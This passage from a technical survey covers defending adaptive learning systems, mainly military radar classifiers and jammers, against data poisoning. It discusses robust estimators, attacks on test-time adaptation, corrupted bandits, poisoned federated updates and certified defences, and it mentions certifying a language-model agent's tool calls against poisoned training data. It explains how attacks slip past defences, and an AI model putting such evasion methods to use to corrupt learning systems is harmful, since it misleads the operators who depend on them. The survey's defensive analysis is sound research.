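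The median, the middle value when all the readings are sorted, depends only on how many readings lie on each side of it. If the attacker puts all his readings far above μ, every reading below the median is honest. These readings make up half of all the data, which is 0.5/0.95 or 52.6% of the honest readings. On the bell curve, that share lies below a point 0.066 above μ. The attacker can't move the median further than that, however extreme his readings are.

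The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that an adversary must control to move the estimate arbitrarily far. It is effectively zero for the mean, because a single reading is enough, and 50% for the median. No rule that treats all readings alike can do better than the median, because an attacker with half the data can submit a shifted copy of the honest readings, and there is then no way to tell from the data which half is real.

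An estimate can be badly wrong well below its breakdown point. The median's largest possible error is 0.32 when the attacker controls 20% of the data, 0.97 at 40% and 2.06 at 49%. Whether an error of 0.97 matters depends on how similar the signals the receiver must distinguish are.

A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest readings and averages the rest. Trimming 10% from each end gives a breakdown point of 10%, and an attacker with 5% of the data can move the result by about 0.09. This trimmed mean is a little less robust than the median, but with no attacker it needs only about 6% more readings than the ordinary mean to be equally precise, while the median needs about 57% more.

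Medians and trimmed means require a stored set of readings to sort. A system that learns from one reading at a time can clip its updates instead:

θ ← θ + η·clip(z − θ),

where clip replaces any difference larger than c with c, and any difference below −c with −c. Engineers do much the same when they train neural networks. The gradient gives the direction and size of the change that an observation calls for, and gradient clipping shortens it if it is too long. In the one-number example, a poisoned reading can then move the estimate by at most ηc. With 5% of the data, the attacker can cause an average error of about 0.53 if c = 10 and 0.08 if c = 1. As c shrinks towards zero, the error approaches the median's 0.066.

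Clipping also prevents the runaway that can occur with a filter centred on its own estimate, because a clipped rule still uses the honest readings that such a filter rejects. When the attacker supplies 33% of the data, which is enough to make the estimate run away under a filter with r = 3, the estimate under a rule clipped at c = 3 settles about 1.5 above μ. With clipping, the estimate runs away only when the attacker supplies at least half the data.

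### What robustness costs when the change is real

A robust rule limits the influence of a small group of unusual readings, whether they are false or true. Suppose a radar that has always transmitted near 0 starts sending 5% of its pulses at 40, in a new mode that guides missiles. The median moves by at most 0.066, just as it would if those readings were poisoned. It is still only about 2 from its old position when the new mode makes up 49% of the pulses, then jumps to about 38 at 51%, so a system that relies on the median hardly responds to the new mode until most pulses use it.

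A clipped rule eventually adapts to a complete change, but slowly. If the true value jumps from 0 to 20 and η = 0.1, the unclipped rule comes within 1 of the new value after 29 readings, while a rule clipped at c = 1 takes about 190. A pilot with less than a minute to respond to a new radar may not have time to wait for 190 readings.

Engineers can reduce this problem by keeping a separate estimate for each emitter or mode, so that readings from the new mode no longer have to outnumber those from the old one before the system learns it. But an estimate for a single enemy radar can't rely on most of its data being honest, and neither a median nor clipping stops the enemy from eventually moving the estimate wherever he wants. These rules are better suited to learning the general background of signals.

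### Robust statistics inside a neural network

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network by subtracting their mean and dividing by a measure of their spread. Test-time adaptation often recalculates the mean and spread from the current batch, which lets hostile images in that batch influence how the network classifies the others.

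In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) replaced the mean in these normalisation layers with the median. They tested it against an attacker who knew the model, the defence and the other images in the batch, and tried to force one chosen image into a chosen category. With TENT on CIFAR-10-C, and 40 hostile images in each batch of 200, the attack succeeded 72% of the time with ordinary normalisation and 18% with MedBN. On ImageNet-C, with 20 hostile images per batch, success fell from 91% to under 1%. The protection weakened as the share of hostile images grew. With a simpler method that only recalculates the normalisation statistics, attacks using 80 hostile images out of 200 on CIFAR-10-C succeeded 38% of the time with MedBN and 99% without it.

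The defence increased error only slightly when there was no attack. With the same simpler method, error rose from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 66.6% to 69.6% on ImageNet-C.

Park and colleagues proved that hostile images can move the median without limit only if they make up at least half the batch. Below that share, the proof guarantees only that the median stays within the range of the honest values, which may be wide. The proof also doesn't cover the spread of the data, which MedBN still measures by averaging squared distances from the median. One extreme value can inflate that average. Using a median for the spread as well cut the attack's success on CIFAR-10-C from 19% to 3%, but raised the error on unattacked ImageNet-C images to 85%, so Park and colleagues kept the average.

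Another attack, adapted to the defence, kept the median of the hostile images close to that of the honest ones. It succeeded only 7% of the time against MedBN. But this adaptation also cut the attack's success against the undefended model from 72% to 32%, so the attack was a poor test of the defence.

Nguyen and Nguyen found a more effective attack. Attackers usually improve a hostile image by calculating how each small change to it affects the result. A median makes this difficult, because slightly changing any value except the middle one leaves the median unchanged. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore prepared their images on the original model, with ordinary normalisation, and then used them against a system running MedBN. The attack succeeded about 80% of the time. Its goal and set-up differed from Park and colleagues', so the success rates aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests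 that MedBN had partly hidden the weakness from attackers instead of removing it.

Other defences slow the model's learning or make it depend less on any one version of an image. Su and colleagues added several of these, one at a time, to entropy minimisation, the method behind TENT, which trains a model to be more confident about the images it receives. They poisoned half the stream, using two attacks. One used images that the model confidently misclassified, and the other used images that left it unsure while steering it away from the right answer. The table shows the error on other users' images in CIFAR-10-C.

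| Method, each row after the second adding to the one above | Error, confident attack | Error, unsure attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Entropy minimisation | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Skip images the model is unsure about | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Require consistent answers on altered copies | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Learn from a slow-moving average of past models | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| Randomly restore some original parameters | 20.4% | 20.3% |

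TENT's error without an attack was 19.7%, so the first three additions together removed almost all the damage. However, the averaging is very slow. Each update keeps 99.9% of the old average, so moving halfway to a new model takes about 690 updates.

The attacks in this test were only partly designed around the defences. The attacker trained a copy of the live model on the live model's answers, and designed the confident attack to get past the rule that skips uncertain images, but neither attack was designed to defeat altered copies and averaging together. Nguyen and Nguyen's test of parameter averaging came closer to that. It used CoTTA, a defence that combines averaging, altered copies and random restoration, and simply blurring, cropping and flipping the hostile images partly revived their attack. Defences that almost eliminate general damage may therefore still let through an attack on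 a few chosen inputs.

Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, tested streams in which every image is hostile. They used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and prepared the attack in advance on a substitute model. TENT's accuracy averaged 28%, and adding MedBN lowered it to 25%. A model that didn't adapt scored 38%. MedBN relies on a median, which limits the influence of hostile images only when most of the images are clean.

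Their own defence, SAFER, makes four altered copies of each image, discards whichever of the five versions agrees least with the others, and learns from a weighted combination of the rest. It raised accuracy to about 80%, although simply compressing each image as a JPEG before adaptation achieved 76%. Koziak and Guo also report that SAFER collapsed under an attack designed around its random alterations. The good evidence for SAFER therefore covers only attacks prepared without knowledge of it.

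None of these defences has held up against every attack designed to get around it. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), a team that includes US Army and Air Force researchers, developed an attack that needs no correctly labelled examples. Their paper, *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, describes existing defences as "almost ineffective" against it.

### Learning from rewards that an enemy can fake

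A jammer that chooses countermeasures by their observed effect is learning from rewards. The simplest version of this task is a bandit problem, in which the learner chooses one of K options with unknown average rewards in each of T rounds. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option.

Efficient bandit algorithms quickly stop trying options that look poor, which makes them easy to fool. Suppose a jammer can use technique A, which defeats a radar in 70% of engagements, or technique B, which defeats it in 50%. If the radar crew hides A's effect the first 20 times, the jammer may abandon A and then average 0.2 fewer successes per engagement for the rest of the mission.

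Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, measure the adversary's interference by taking the largest change it made to any option's reward in each round and adding these up to get a total, C. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a faked outcome adds at most 1 to C.

The algorithm by Lykouris and colleagues runs several learners side by side and uses some of them much less often than others. A learner used with probability 1/64 in each round receives, on average, 1/64 of the corruption. If the total corruption, C, is 64, that is about one faked outcome. The less often a learner is used, the more slowly it reaches conclusions, but those conclusions are more reliable, so the algorithm gives them priority over the faster learners' conclusions. The extra regret grows in proportion to C, and the algorithm works even when C isn't known in advance.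 Lykouris and colleagues also proved that this proportional growth is unavoidable for any algorithm that is close to optimal without corruption.

In their bound, C is multiplied by a factor that grows when the best options are close in quality. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) removed that factor. Its regret bound is the ordinary regret plus K × C, leaving out constants and logarithms. The algorithm tries apparently poor options less often but never drops them for good, so a technique that looked bad because of faked results can recover.

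These guarantees are weak for short missions. K × C is 270 with the nine countermeasures in Haigh's chart and 30 faked outcomes in 1,000 engagements, which is more than a quarter of the most the jammer could lose. If the enemy fakes every outcome, C can reach 1,000 and the bound no longer limits the jammer's losses.

For a jammer, C measures the gap between the effect it observes and its actual effect. The algorithm can't limit C, so the limit has to come from what the enemy must give up to deceive the jammer. To make a useless technique look successful, a radar crew must act as if it has lost the aircraft, and may have to give up a shot. Making a good technique look useless may be easier. If another sensor is tracking the aircraft, the crew can keep pointing the radar at it as though the jamming had failed. A missile-warning sensor would reduce C, because the jammer would depend less on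 the radar's visible behaviour.

The theory also assumes that each technique's real success rate stays the same. If the enemy modifies the radar so that A stops working, the genuine failures look the same as faked ones, and an algorithm built to tolerate faked failures will be slow to stop using A. The median is similarly slow to reflect a genuine new mode.

In reinforcement learning, the learner's actions also affect the situations it meets next, so an enemy can interfere with both the situations and the rewards. *Corruption-Robust Exploration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) extends the corruption model to this case. All these results are mathematical proofs about idealised problems and do not measure how often a radar crew could fake an outcome.

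### Groups of platforms that share updates

Several aircraft can learn together if each one calculates an update from its own data and a central node combines the updates. If the node averages them, one bad update can move the shared model anywhere. Robust aggregation methods replace the average. One of them, the coordinate-wise median, takes the median of the updates for each parameter separately. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard et al., 2017) introduced another, Krum, which chooses a single update that lies close to many others. If f of the n aircraft may be hostile, Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the smallest total. It requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so a group of ten aircraft can tolerate up to three hostile ones.

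An aircraft can count as hostile in this sense even if nobody has broken into its computer. If a deceptive radar has corrupted the data it learns from, it will send a poisoned update. If all ten aircraft are receiving that radar's signals, their updates will be wrong in the same way, and robust aggregation will accept them because they are consistent with one another.

Even a minority of hostile participants can damage a model by sending updates that stay within the normal variation between honest ones. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that such small changes evaded the defences of the time, including Krum and the trimmed mean. When 20% of the participants were hostile, the attack reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 image classifier by 50%.

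Small changes add up over repeated rounds. If 20% of updates are hostile and the honest ones follow a bell curve, the hostile updates can shift the median by up to 0.32 standard deviations in one round. Shifts of that size in the same direction would total 32 standard deviations after 100 rounds, unless the honest updates begin to counteract them. Random errors of the same size would partly cancel and typically total only about 3 standard deviations.

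Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that attackers can exploit aggregation rules in this way when the rules consider each round separately. Their solution has each participant send a running average of its own recent updates, and the node clips whatever lies too far from the previous combined update. Averaging cancels much of the honest participants' random variation, which makes manipulated updates harder to disguise. If each average keeps 90% of its old value, the variation between honest participants falls to about 23% of its former size, and the possible shift per round in the example falls from 0.32 to about 0.07.

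The averages also take several rounds to reflect a genuine change. The proof assumes that all honest participants draw their data from the same source, but aircraft in different places detect different emitters. The first aircraft to encounter a new radar would send an unusual but legitimate update, and the node would clip it.

Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPoisonTTP*, attacked a group of models that share what they learn through test-time adaptation. Five of the ten participants were hostile and poisoned half the images in each of their batches. The attacker could see the shared model but not the other participants' data or updates. On CIFAR-100-C, with TENT and simple averaging, the honest participants' accuracy fell from 68.1% to 55.2%. On CIFAR-10-C, it fell from 81.2% to 78.0%.

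The same experiments include participants that adapted alone. On CIFAR-100-C, the honest ones still scored 67.2% during the attack, so nearly all the damage to the others came through sharing. Sharing hadn't helped before the attack, since participants that adapted alone scored 68.6% when nobody was hostile. A model that never adapted scored 53.2%, so the attack removed most of the benefit of adapting. With CoTTA, accuracy fell to 50.7%, which is lower than without adapting.

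Iftee and colleagues tried three other ways of combining updates, and with TENT on CIFAR-100-C all of them left honest participants at about 55%. Those methods were designed to handle differences in participants' data, not hostile participants. The study didn't test Krum, the coordinate-wise median or Karimireddy and colleagues' method, though neither Krum nor the median would have had a guarantee with five hostile participants out of ten. It also didn't test how well robust aggregation protects shared test-time adaptation from a smaller hostile minority.

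Under attack, overall accuracy on CIFAR-100-C was 63.5% when participants learned from batches of 200 images and 47.0% with batches of ten. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause of this difference, because smaller batches also meant more frequent sharing (1,500 rounds instead of 75) and can make adaptation less reliable even without an attack. Aircraft that exchange updates every few seconds, each based on a handful of pulses, would be closer to the ten-image case.

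## Proofs that bound the damage an attacker can do

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can do more than a stated amount of damage. It covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas a test of a defence covers only the attacks that the testers thought of trying. The limit of εr on the average error in the one-number example is a small certificate.

The limits usually concern how many observations the attacker can add, remove or alter, and sometimes how far he can shift each one, but rarely what he knows. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows the model, its starting parameters, the data and the training settings. Such a certificate remains valid even if the enemy captures and studies the equipment, as long as his changes to the data stay within the limits.

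Known attacks put a lower bound on the worst damage an attacker can do, and certificates put an upper bound on it. If the best known attack raises a model's error to 10% and a certificate caps it at 40%, the worst case lies between those two figures. Sosnin and colleagues call a method sound if it never certifies anything false, and complete if it certifies everything that is true. Most practical methods are sound but incomplete, because their approximations overestimate the possible damage. Failing to certify a system therefore doesn't prove that an attack exists.

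Certificates also differ in what they cover. The 2017 bound for outlier removal covers a model's average error, whereas most later methods certify one prediction at a time, guaranteeing that no attack within the budget could have changed how the model classifies that signal. A certified prediction can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, which *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) defines as the percentage of inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose classification no attack within the budget could change.

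### Splitting the data and taking a vote

One bad training example can change every parameter of a neural network, which makes its effect hard to calculate. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids this calculation by limiting how many models each example can affect.

The method first sorts the training examples into k groups with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example's contents into a number. For images, the group number is the remainder when the sum of the pixel values is divided by k. An example's group depends only on the example itself, so an attacker cannot move honest examples to other groups by adding his own. The method then trains a separate model on each group, fixing the order of the data and the random seed so that the same group always produces the same model. All k models vote on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

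An added example enters one group, so it can change one model and one vote. Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 that a signal comes from a hostile radar. Each changed vote narrows the lead by two. Nine added examples can at worst make the result 26 to 24, and the answer stands. Ten can produce a tie, which a fixed rule then settles. In general, the answer survives

⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋

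added or removed examples, where t is 1 if the tie rule favours the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the old version may leave one group and the new version enter another. The 35–15 vote is therefore certain to survive only four altered examples. An enemy radar crew can't alter what a receiver has already recorded, but it can transmit more, so nine is the relevant number for a jammer.

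This argument holds whatever the poisoned examples look like. Its weakness is that each model learns from so little data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. The last column below gives the number of training examples an attacker could add or remove with correct answers still guaranteed for half the test images.

| Training data | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes survived |
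|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits, 60,000 images | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 images | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 images | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 1,000 | 44.5% | Fewer than half correct |

With k models, no answer can be guaranteed against more than k/2 changes to the training set. Adding models raises this limit but leaves each model with fewer examples, and on tasks harder than recognizing digits, the loss of accuracy soon outweighs the gain. The nine images for CIFAR-10 are 0.018% of its training set.

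The results improve greatly if the attacker can change only the labels. All the models can then share features learned from the unlabelled images, and 1,000 of them reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 while withstanding 392 changed labels. That guarantee does not hold against an enemy who supplies the signals themselves, but engineers could adapt part of the idea. They could train the feature-extracting layers on trusted recordings before the mission, freeze them, and train only k small final layers in flight. Poisoned signals could then never alter the shared layers. This would fit Haigh's suggestion of retraining only the last layer, but none of these experiments used radio signals.

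More sophisticated methods may not do much better than splitting and voting. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no method trained on N examples can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. If that is right, splitting and voting is within a constant factor of the best achievable, provided the individual models learn efficiently. A jammer that has 20 observations of a new radar and needs ten to recognise it could then tolerate only a few bad ones, and a jammer that acts on a single observation cannot use voting at all.

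The approach has since spread to much larger models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses it to certify which software tools a language-model agent calls when 0.5% of its training data is poisoned. Training takes little more computation than usual, but every answer requires running many models, and an aircraft has little computing power to spare.

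### Limiting the attacker's time instead of his numbers

A radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second can exceed a limit of nine examples almost at once. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) instead limit the attacker's time and let him add or remove any amount of data. They measure an attack by its earliness, which is how long ago it began, and its duration, which is the time from the first poisoned example to the last.

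The defence divides time into periods and trains one new model in each, using data from the last n periods. The most recent k models vote. An attack that began τ periods ago can have affected only the last τ models. An attack that lasted τ periods at some unknown time can have affected at most τ + n − 1 models in a row, because each model is trained on n periods of data.

Suppose 24 models vote, each trained on data from a different period, and the attack began eight periods ago. If the 16 older models split 13 to 3, the attacker cannot change the answer, because even if all eight recent models vote for the runner-up, the result is 13 to 11.

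Wang and Feizi tested this by having models sort 191,939 HuffPost news headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. The best ordinary model, retrained each month on the latest month's headlines, was right 54% of the time. With 24 monthly models, they certified what they call a sizable share of the answers against attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier or lasted up to 6–9 months, with little loss of accuracy.

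The method assumes that attackers can't falsify the time stamps. That suits a radio receiver well, since its own clock records when each signal arrived. If the system has already learned from data of unknown quality, the same vote count also shows how long an attack must have lasted to change the current answer.

Unfortunately, the protection also delays correct updates. Suppose all 24 models agree about a radar, each period lasts one second, and the radar really changes its behaviour. The correct new answer needs 13 votes, so the system takes about 13 seconds to adopt it, about as long as an attacker needs to plant a false one.

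Any certificate for an individual prediction limits the effect of genuine observations as well as false ones. If it proves that nine added observations cannot change an answer, nine genuine ones cannot change it either, which conflicts with Haigh's goal of learning from a single observation. The conflict is less severe when the models split almost evenly over an unfamiliar signal. The certificate is then close to zero, so a few new observations can decide the answer, whether they are genuine or false.

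### Tracking every parameter the attacker could reach

Voting requires engineers to replace one model with many. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses an ordinary neural network as it trains. For each parameter, the method tracks lower and upper limits that enclose every value the attacker could have produced so far.

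The two limits start out equal because the attacker has not yet done anything. For each batch of data, the method calculates the smallest and largest change that training could make to each parameter, allowing for up to n poisoned examples in the batch and any poisoning of earlier batches, and widens the limits accordingly. When training ends, it checks whether every combination of parameters within the limits gives the same answer for a particular input. If so, no permitted attack could have changed that answer. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, training must also clip each example's influence, because the limits would otherwise be infinite.

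These limits are always valid but can become too wide to be useful, as the one-number example shows. Suppose the system updates its estimate after every batch of 100 readings with η = 0.1, and the attacker can shift one reading per batch by up to 10 in either direction. The possible batch averages span 0.2, so the possible estimates never span more than 0.2 either. But the basic interval calculation gives a span of 0.32 after ten batches and 23 after 50. This happens because the current estimate appears twice in the update rule, and the calculation combines its highest value in one place with its lowest in the other, even though the estimate has only one value at a time.

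For neural networks, the method also assumes the worst poisoning of every parameter at once, although no single attack could achieve that. Sosnin and colleagues found that the limits were looser for larger models and longer training, and they often needed bigger batches or shorter training than usual to prove anything useful. Calculating the limits typically makes training take less than twice as long. In a comparison on handwritten digits with changed labels, splitting and voting gave a better guarantee at every attack size, though it needed 3,000 models.

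One of their experiments resembles in-mission adaptation. They trained a network to tell normal from abnormal retinal scans, leaving out the rarest disease, and later retrained its fully connected layer with that disease included. Each batch held 6,000 scans, half of them from the new disease. The attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch before the certified accuracy fell to the original network's accuracy. Up to that point, adapting under attack is provably at least as accurate on the test scans as not adapting. A commander would want this comparison because the alternative to in-mission adaptation is usually to keep the validated baseline. However, a jammer that updates on a handful of pulses doesn't have thousands of clean samples to limit the effect of the poisoned ones.

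Sosnin and colleagues' 2025 framework can compute tighter bounds by adding mixed-integer programming, which takes more computation but can rule out impossible combinations of values. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses the same technique to look for exact answers.

### An attacker who watches the system learn

A model that adapts during a mission updates after each observation, so it has no finished dataset. Bose and colleagues developed what they describe as the first general framework for certifying such a model against a dynamic adversary.

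They model the attack as a Markov decision process, the standard model of a sequence of choices whose results depend partly on chance. The state is the learner's current parameters, θ, and the action is the poisoned value z that the attacker prepares. The learner receives z with probability ε and an honest observation otherwise, and the update rule then produces the new parameters, θ′. The attacker tries to maximize the long-run average of the damage at each step, ℓ(θ), which could be the model's current error.

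Checking every possible strategy would be hopeless. Bose and colleagues' Theorem 1 replaces that search with a single maximum:

average damage ≤ max over θ and z of [ ℓ(θ) + E λ(θ′) − λ(θ) ].

Here z ranges over the values the attacker may send, θ ranges over the parameters the learner could have, and E λ(θ′) is the expected value of λ after the next update. The inequality holds for any function λ that assigns a number to each θ.

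We can think of λ as a measure of how well the parameters position the attacker to do harm later. The difference E λ(θ′) − λ(θ) is the expected change in λ over one step. In the long run the process settles into a steady pattern in which these changes average out to zero. The average of the whole bracket then equals the average damage, so the average damage can't exceed the bracket's maximum.

The one-number example makes this concrete. Let the true value be 0, let the damage be the error θ itself, and choose λ(θ) = θ/η. Honest readings average 0, so the next estimate is on average (1−η)θ + ηεz. Substituting this into the bracket gives

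θ + [(1−η)θ + ηεz]/η − θ/η = εz.

The current estimate has cancelled out. Since z cannot exceed r, the average error cannot exceed εr, the same limit as before. With λ = 0, the bracket would be just θ, and the bound would be the largest error the system could ever make. That bound is true but useless, so most of the work is finding a good λ. Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions, which a computer can search efficiently.

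#### Choosing the learning rate and regularization

A bound that depends on the system's settings can also help the designer choose them. Squared error is a useful example because it penalises fluctuation as well as drift. If the honest readings have a variance of 1, and the attacker again has 5% of the data and a reach of 10, the best quadratic λ bounds the average squared error at 0.71 for η = 0.1 and 0.30 for η = 0.01. An attacker who sends 10 every time achieves 0.55 and 0.28, so the true worst case at the faster rate lies between 0.55 and 0.71. Lowering η further moves the bound towards 0.25, the square of the drift, but never below it, and makes the system learn more slowly.

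Bose and colleagues choose settings by minimising the loss without an attack plus κ times the certificate, where κ expresses how much the designer cares about attacks. The loss and the certificate both depend on the honest data, which the designer can't see in advance, so Bose and colleagues average over practice problems that are supposed to resemble the real one.

For a linear classifier with two classes, they use the update

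θ ← (1 − ση)θ + ηz,

where z is the input multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, and scaled to a length of at most 1. The learner adds the ηz term only if it currently gets the example wrong or only narrowly right. Otherwise it just shrinks θ slightly. The shrinking is called regularization and σ sets its strength. As long as θ starts within a distance of 1/σ from zero, it can never leave that range, whatever the attacker sends. A larger σ gives the attacker less room, but it also makes the model forget honest lessons faster.

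#### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, Bose and colleagues estimated an average in 20 dimensions and added random noise to each update as the defence. They tuned the noise on ten random distributions and tested it on 50 more. They report that it did much better against a dynamic attacker than no defence.

That result is hard to reconcile with the theory. An attacker who sees every update can work out the noise, subtract it, and make the same choices he would have made without it. The noise then adds its own squared error to the damage he was already doing, so it can only make the worst case worse. The improvement presumably reflects how the particular attack in the test responded to noise, and designers shouldn't rely on it.

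The results for regularization are more convincing. Bose and colleagues trained classifiers to separate pairs of image classes drawn from handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, with an attacker who controlled 1% to 5% of the data. They tried five learning rates and five regularization strengths. For the task of telling 1s from 7s, for instance, they tuned these settings on other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9. They ran three kinds of attack: one large step in the most harmful direction, several smaller steps, and reversed labels.

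The damage always stayed below the certificate, as it must if the mathematics is right, so this result is more a check on the calculations than independent evidence. Settings with poor certificates also did badly under the actual attacks, which is more informative because it suggests that the bound can guide a designer's choice even when it is loose. The certificates limit hinge loss, a training penalty that is at least 1 for every wrong answer, so a certificate above 1 puts no limit on the error rate.

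The third experiment used HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings of chatbot answers. BERT, a pretrained language model, turned each answer into a list of numbers, from which a linear model learned to predict the answer's rating for helpfulness or correctness. Only the linear model learned, just as only the last layer of a jammer's network would learn if engineers froze the rest and retrained that layer in flight. This is mathematically the closest that any published certificate comes to Haigh's design, although the data is unrelated to radar.

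Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. They suggest that AI might help find suitable functions λ, since researchers have already used it to discover similar functions that prove physical systems stable. No extension to deep networks appears to have followed. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studies a similar attacker, who knows the current state of a model that learns one task after another. The paper limits the average size of each disturbance rather than the attacker's share of the data, and derives limits on how much regularization can achieve against this attacker.

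### Certificates for learning from rewards

A jammer that learns which countermeasures work needs a guarantee about its actions. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) certifies offline reinforcement learning, in which a system trains on recorded episodes without interacting with its surroundings. It trains a separate policy on each part of the recordings and lets the policies vote on each action, as Levine and Feizi's models vote on each class.

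This guarantees that a limited number of poisoned recordings cannot change the action in a given situation, such as braking for a pedestrian. It also guarantees a minimum total reward over a whole episode. To calculate that minimum, COPA follows every action the attacker could have caused, every situation that might result, and so on. The number of branches grows exponentially, and the method works only if each action has a single predictable result, which is not the case against an enemy radar crew.

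COPA can also pool votes from several successive moments. Pooling strengthened the guarantees in Freeway, a video game in which the right action tends to stay the same for a while, but usually not in Breakout or a highway-driving simulation, where the right action changes quickly.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for predictable results. One of them works at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, and the Australian Department of Defence partly funded the work. Their method adds random noise to each training update to achieve differential privacy, a property that computer scientists developed to conceal whether a dataset includes any particular person. If no single record has much effect on the result, a few poisoned ones can't have much effect either. The guarantee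 is

reward after poisoning ≥ e^(−p) × (clean reward − bδ),

where b is the largest possible reward, and p and δ measure how much the poisoned recordings could influence training. If p is 0.69 and δ is negligible, the policy keeps at least half its reward. Here the noise makes training less sensitive to individual recordings, and the proof accounts for that effect explicitly.

In the video game Freeway, Liu and colleagues' method could guarantee half the reward earned without an attack when 7.17% of the recorded games were poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. This comparison exaggerates the improvement. COPA's figure presumably comes from a larger dataset, because 0.008% of their 976 recordings is less than one recording. A fairer test compares how many poisoned games each method could tolerate per decision, on average, when both performed about equally well without an attack. With one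 standard learning algorithm, Liu and colleagues' method tolerated 58.7 in Freeway and COPA tolerated 10.1, but in Breakout the figures were only 7.6 and 6.6.

The noise also reduces performance when nobody attacks. At the strongest setting, the same algorithm's average score fell from 20.1 to 16.0 in Freeway and from 385 to 268 in Breakout. With another algorithm, the Breakout score fell from 389 to 103.

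Both methods learn from a fixed set of recordings and then stop learning, so they suit retraining between missions better than adaptation during one. Wu and colleagues warn users not to trust COPA's guarantee blindly if an attacker could change many recordings.

### Testing the assumptions against combat

All these guarantees require a limit, ε, on the attacker's contribution, and no instrument on an aircraft measures that contribution. Designers can calculate certificates for several values of ε, as Bose and colleagues did for 1% to 5%, but choosing among them requires a judgement about the enemy. For a jammer learning about a single hostile radar, ε is 1, and the bound in the one-number example is r.

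Engineers could try to enforce a limit, such as letting any one emitter supply at most one update in 20. An enemy with several transmitters could get around this. The limit would also most slow the system's learning about whichever radar would otherwise supply the most updates, and that radar may be guiding the weapon about to fire.

The damage depends on when poisoned observations arrive as well as how many there are. Bose and colleagues assume that the attacker has the same chance of supplying each observation, which scatters the poisoned ones among the honest ones. A real enemy can send them in a burst. Suppose 50 of 1,000 observations are poisoned, with η = 0.1 and r = 10. If all 50 arrive in a row, the estimate moves to 9.95 from the truth and stays more than 5 away for about 50 observations, but the average error over all 1,000 is still about 0.5.

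This also shows that a long-run average may mean little in a short engagement. An average error of 0.5 is reassuring for a receiver that maps background signals over several hours, but it doesn't protect a pilot if the error reaches 9.95 during the half-minute when a missile is in the air. The voting methods and the parameter limits avoid this problem because they certify the system's answer at a particular moment. For a jammer, a certificate that bounds the largest error within the next few hundred observations would be more useful than one that bounds the average over an unlimited future.

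The honest data also causes problems. Bose and colleagues' certificate applies to a known distribution, or to one that resembles the practice problems. Practice on digits is fair preparation for other digits, but armed forces keep some radar modes secret until war begins, so the signals that most need in-mission adaptation are the least likely to resemble the practice problems. Voting doesn't require a known distribution, but it can certify an answer that is out of date. In Wang and Feizi's experiment, models trained on the latest month classified 59% of world-news headlines correctly, compared with only 26% for models trained on the latest 12 months.

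The proofs also assume that the honest data does not depend on what the model does. A jammer breaks that assumption whenever it acts. If one poisoned observation makes it switch countermeasures, the radar responds to a different technique, so every later observation differs from what the jammer would otherwise have recorded, even if the enemy sends no more false signals. By Levine and Feizi's way of counting, that single false signal may have changed hundreds of examples. The guarantees are therefore better suited to a receiver that only listens than to a jammer that learns from the results of its own transmissions.

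Finally, designers have to decide how much accuracy to give up. Suppose an ordinary adaptive classifier is right 90% of the time in normal use and 40% under attack, while a certified one is right 70% of the time in normal use and 50% under attack. The certified classifier gives more correct answers overall only if the enemy attacks in more than two-thirds of encounters. A designer might still prefer it if one mistake, such as taking a missile-guidance radar for a civil one, would be fatal. Alternatively, the aircraft could act on the ordinary classifier's answer, run the voting models only as a check, and warn the crew when the vote is so narrow that a few false signals could have produced the answer.

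## Limits on how far parameters may move

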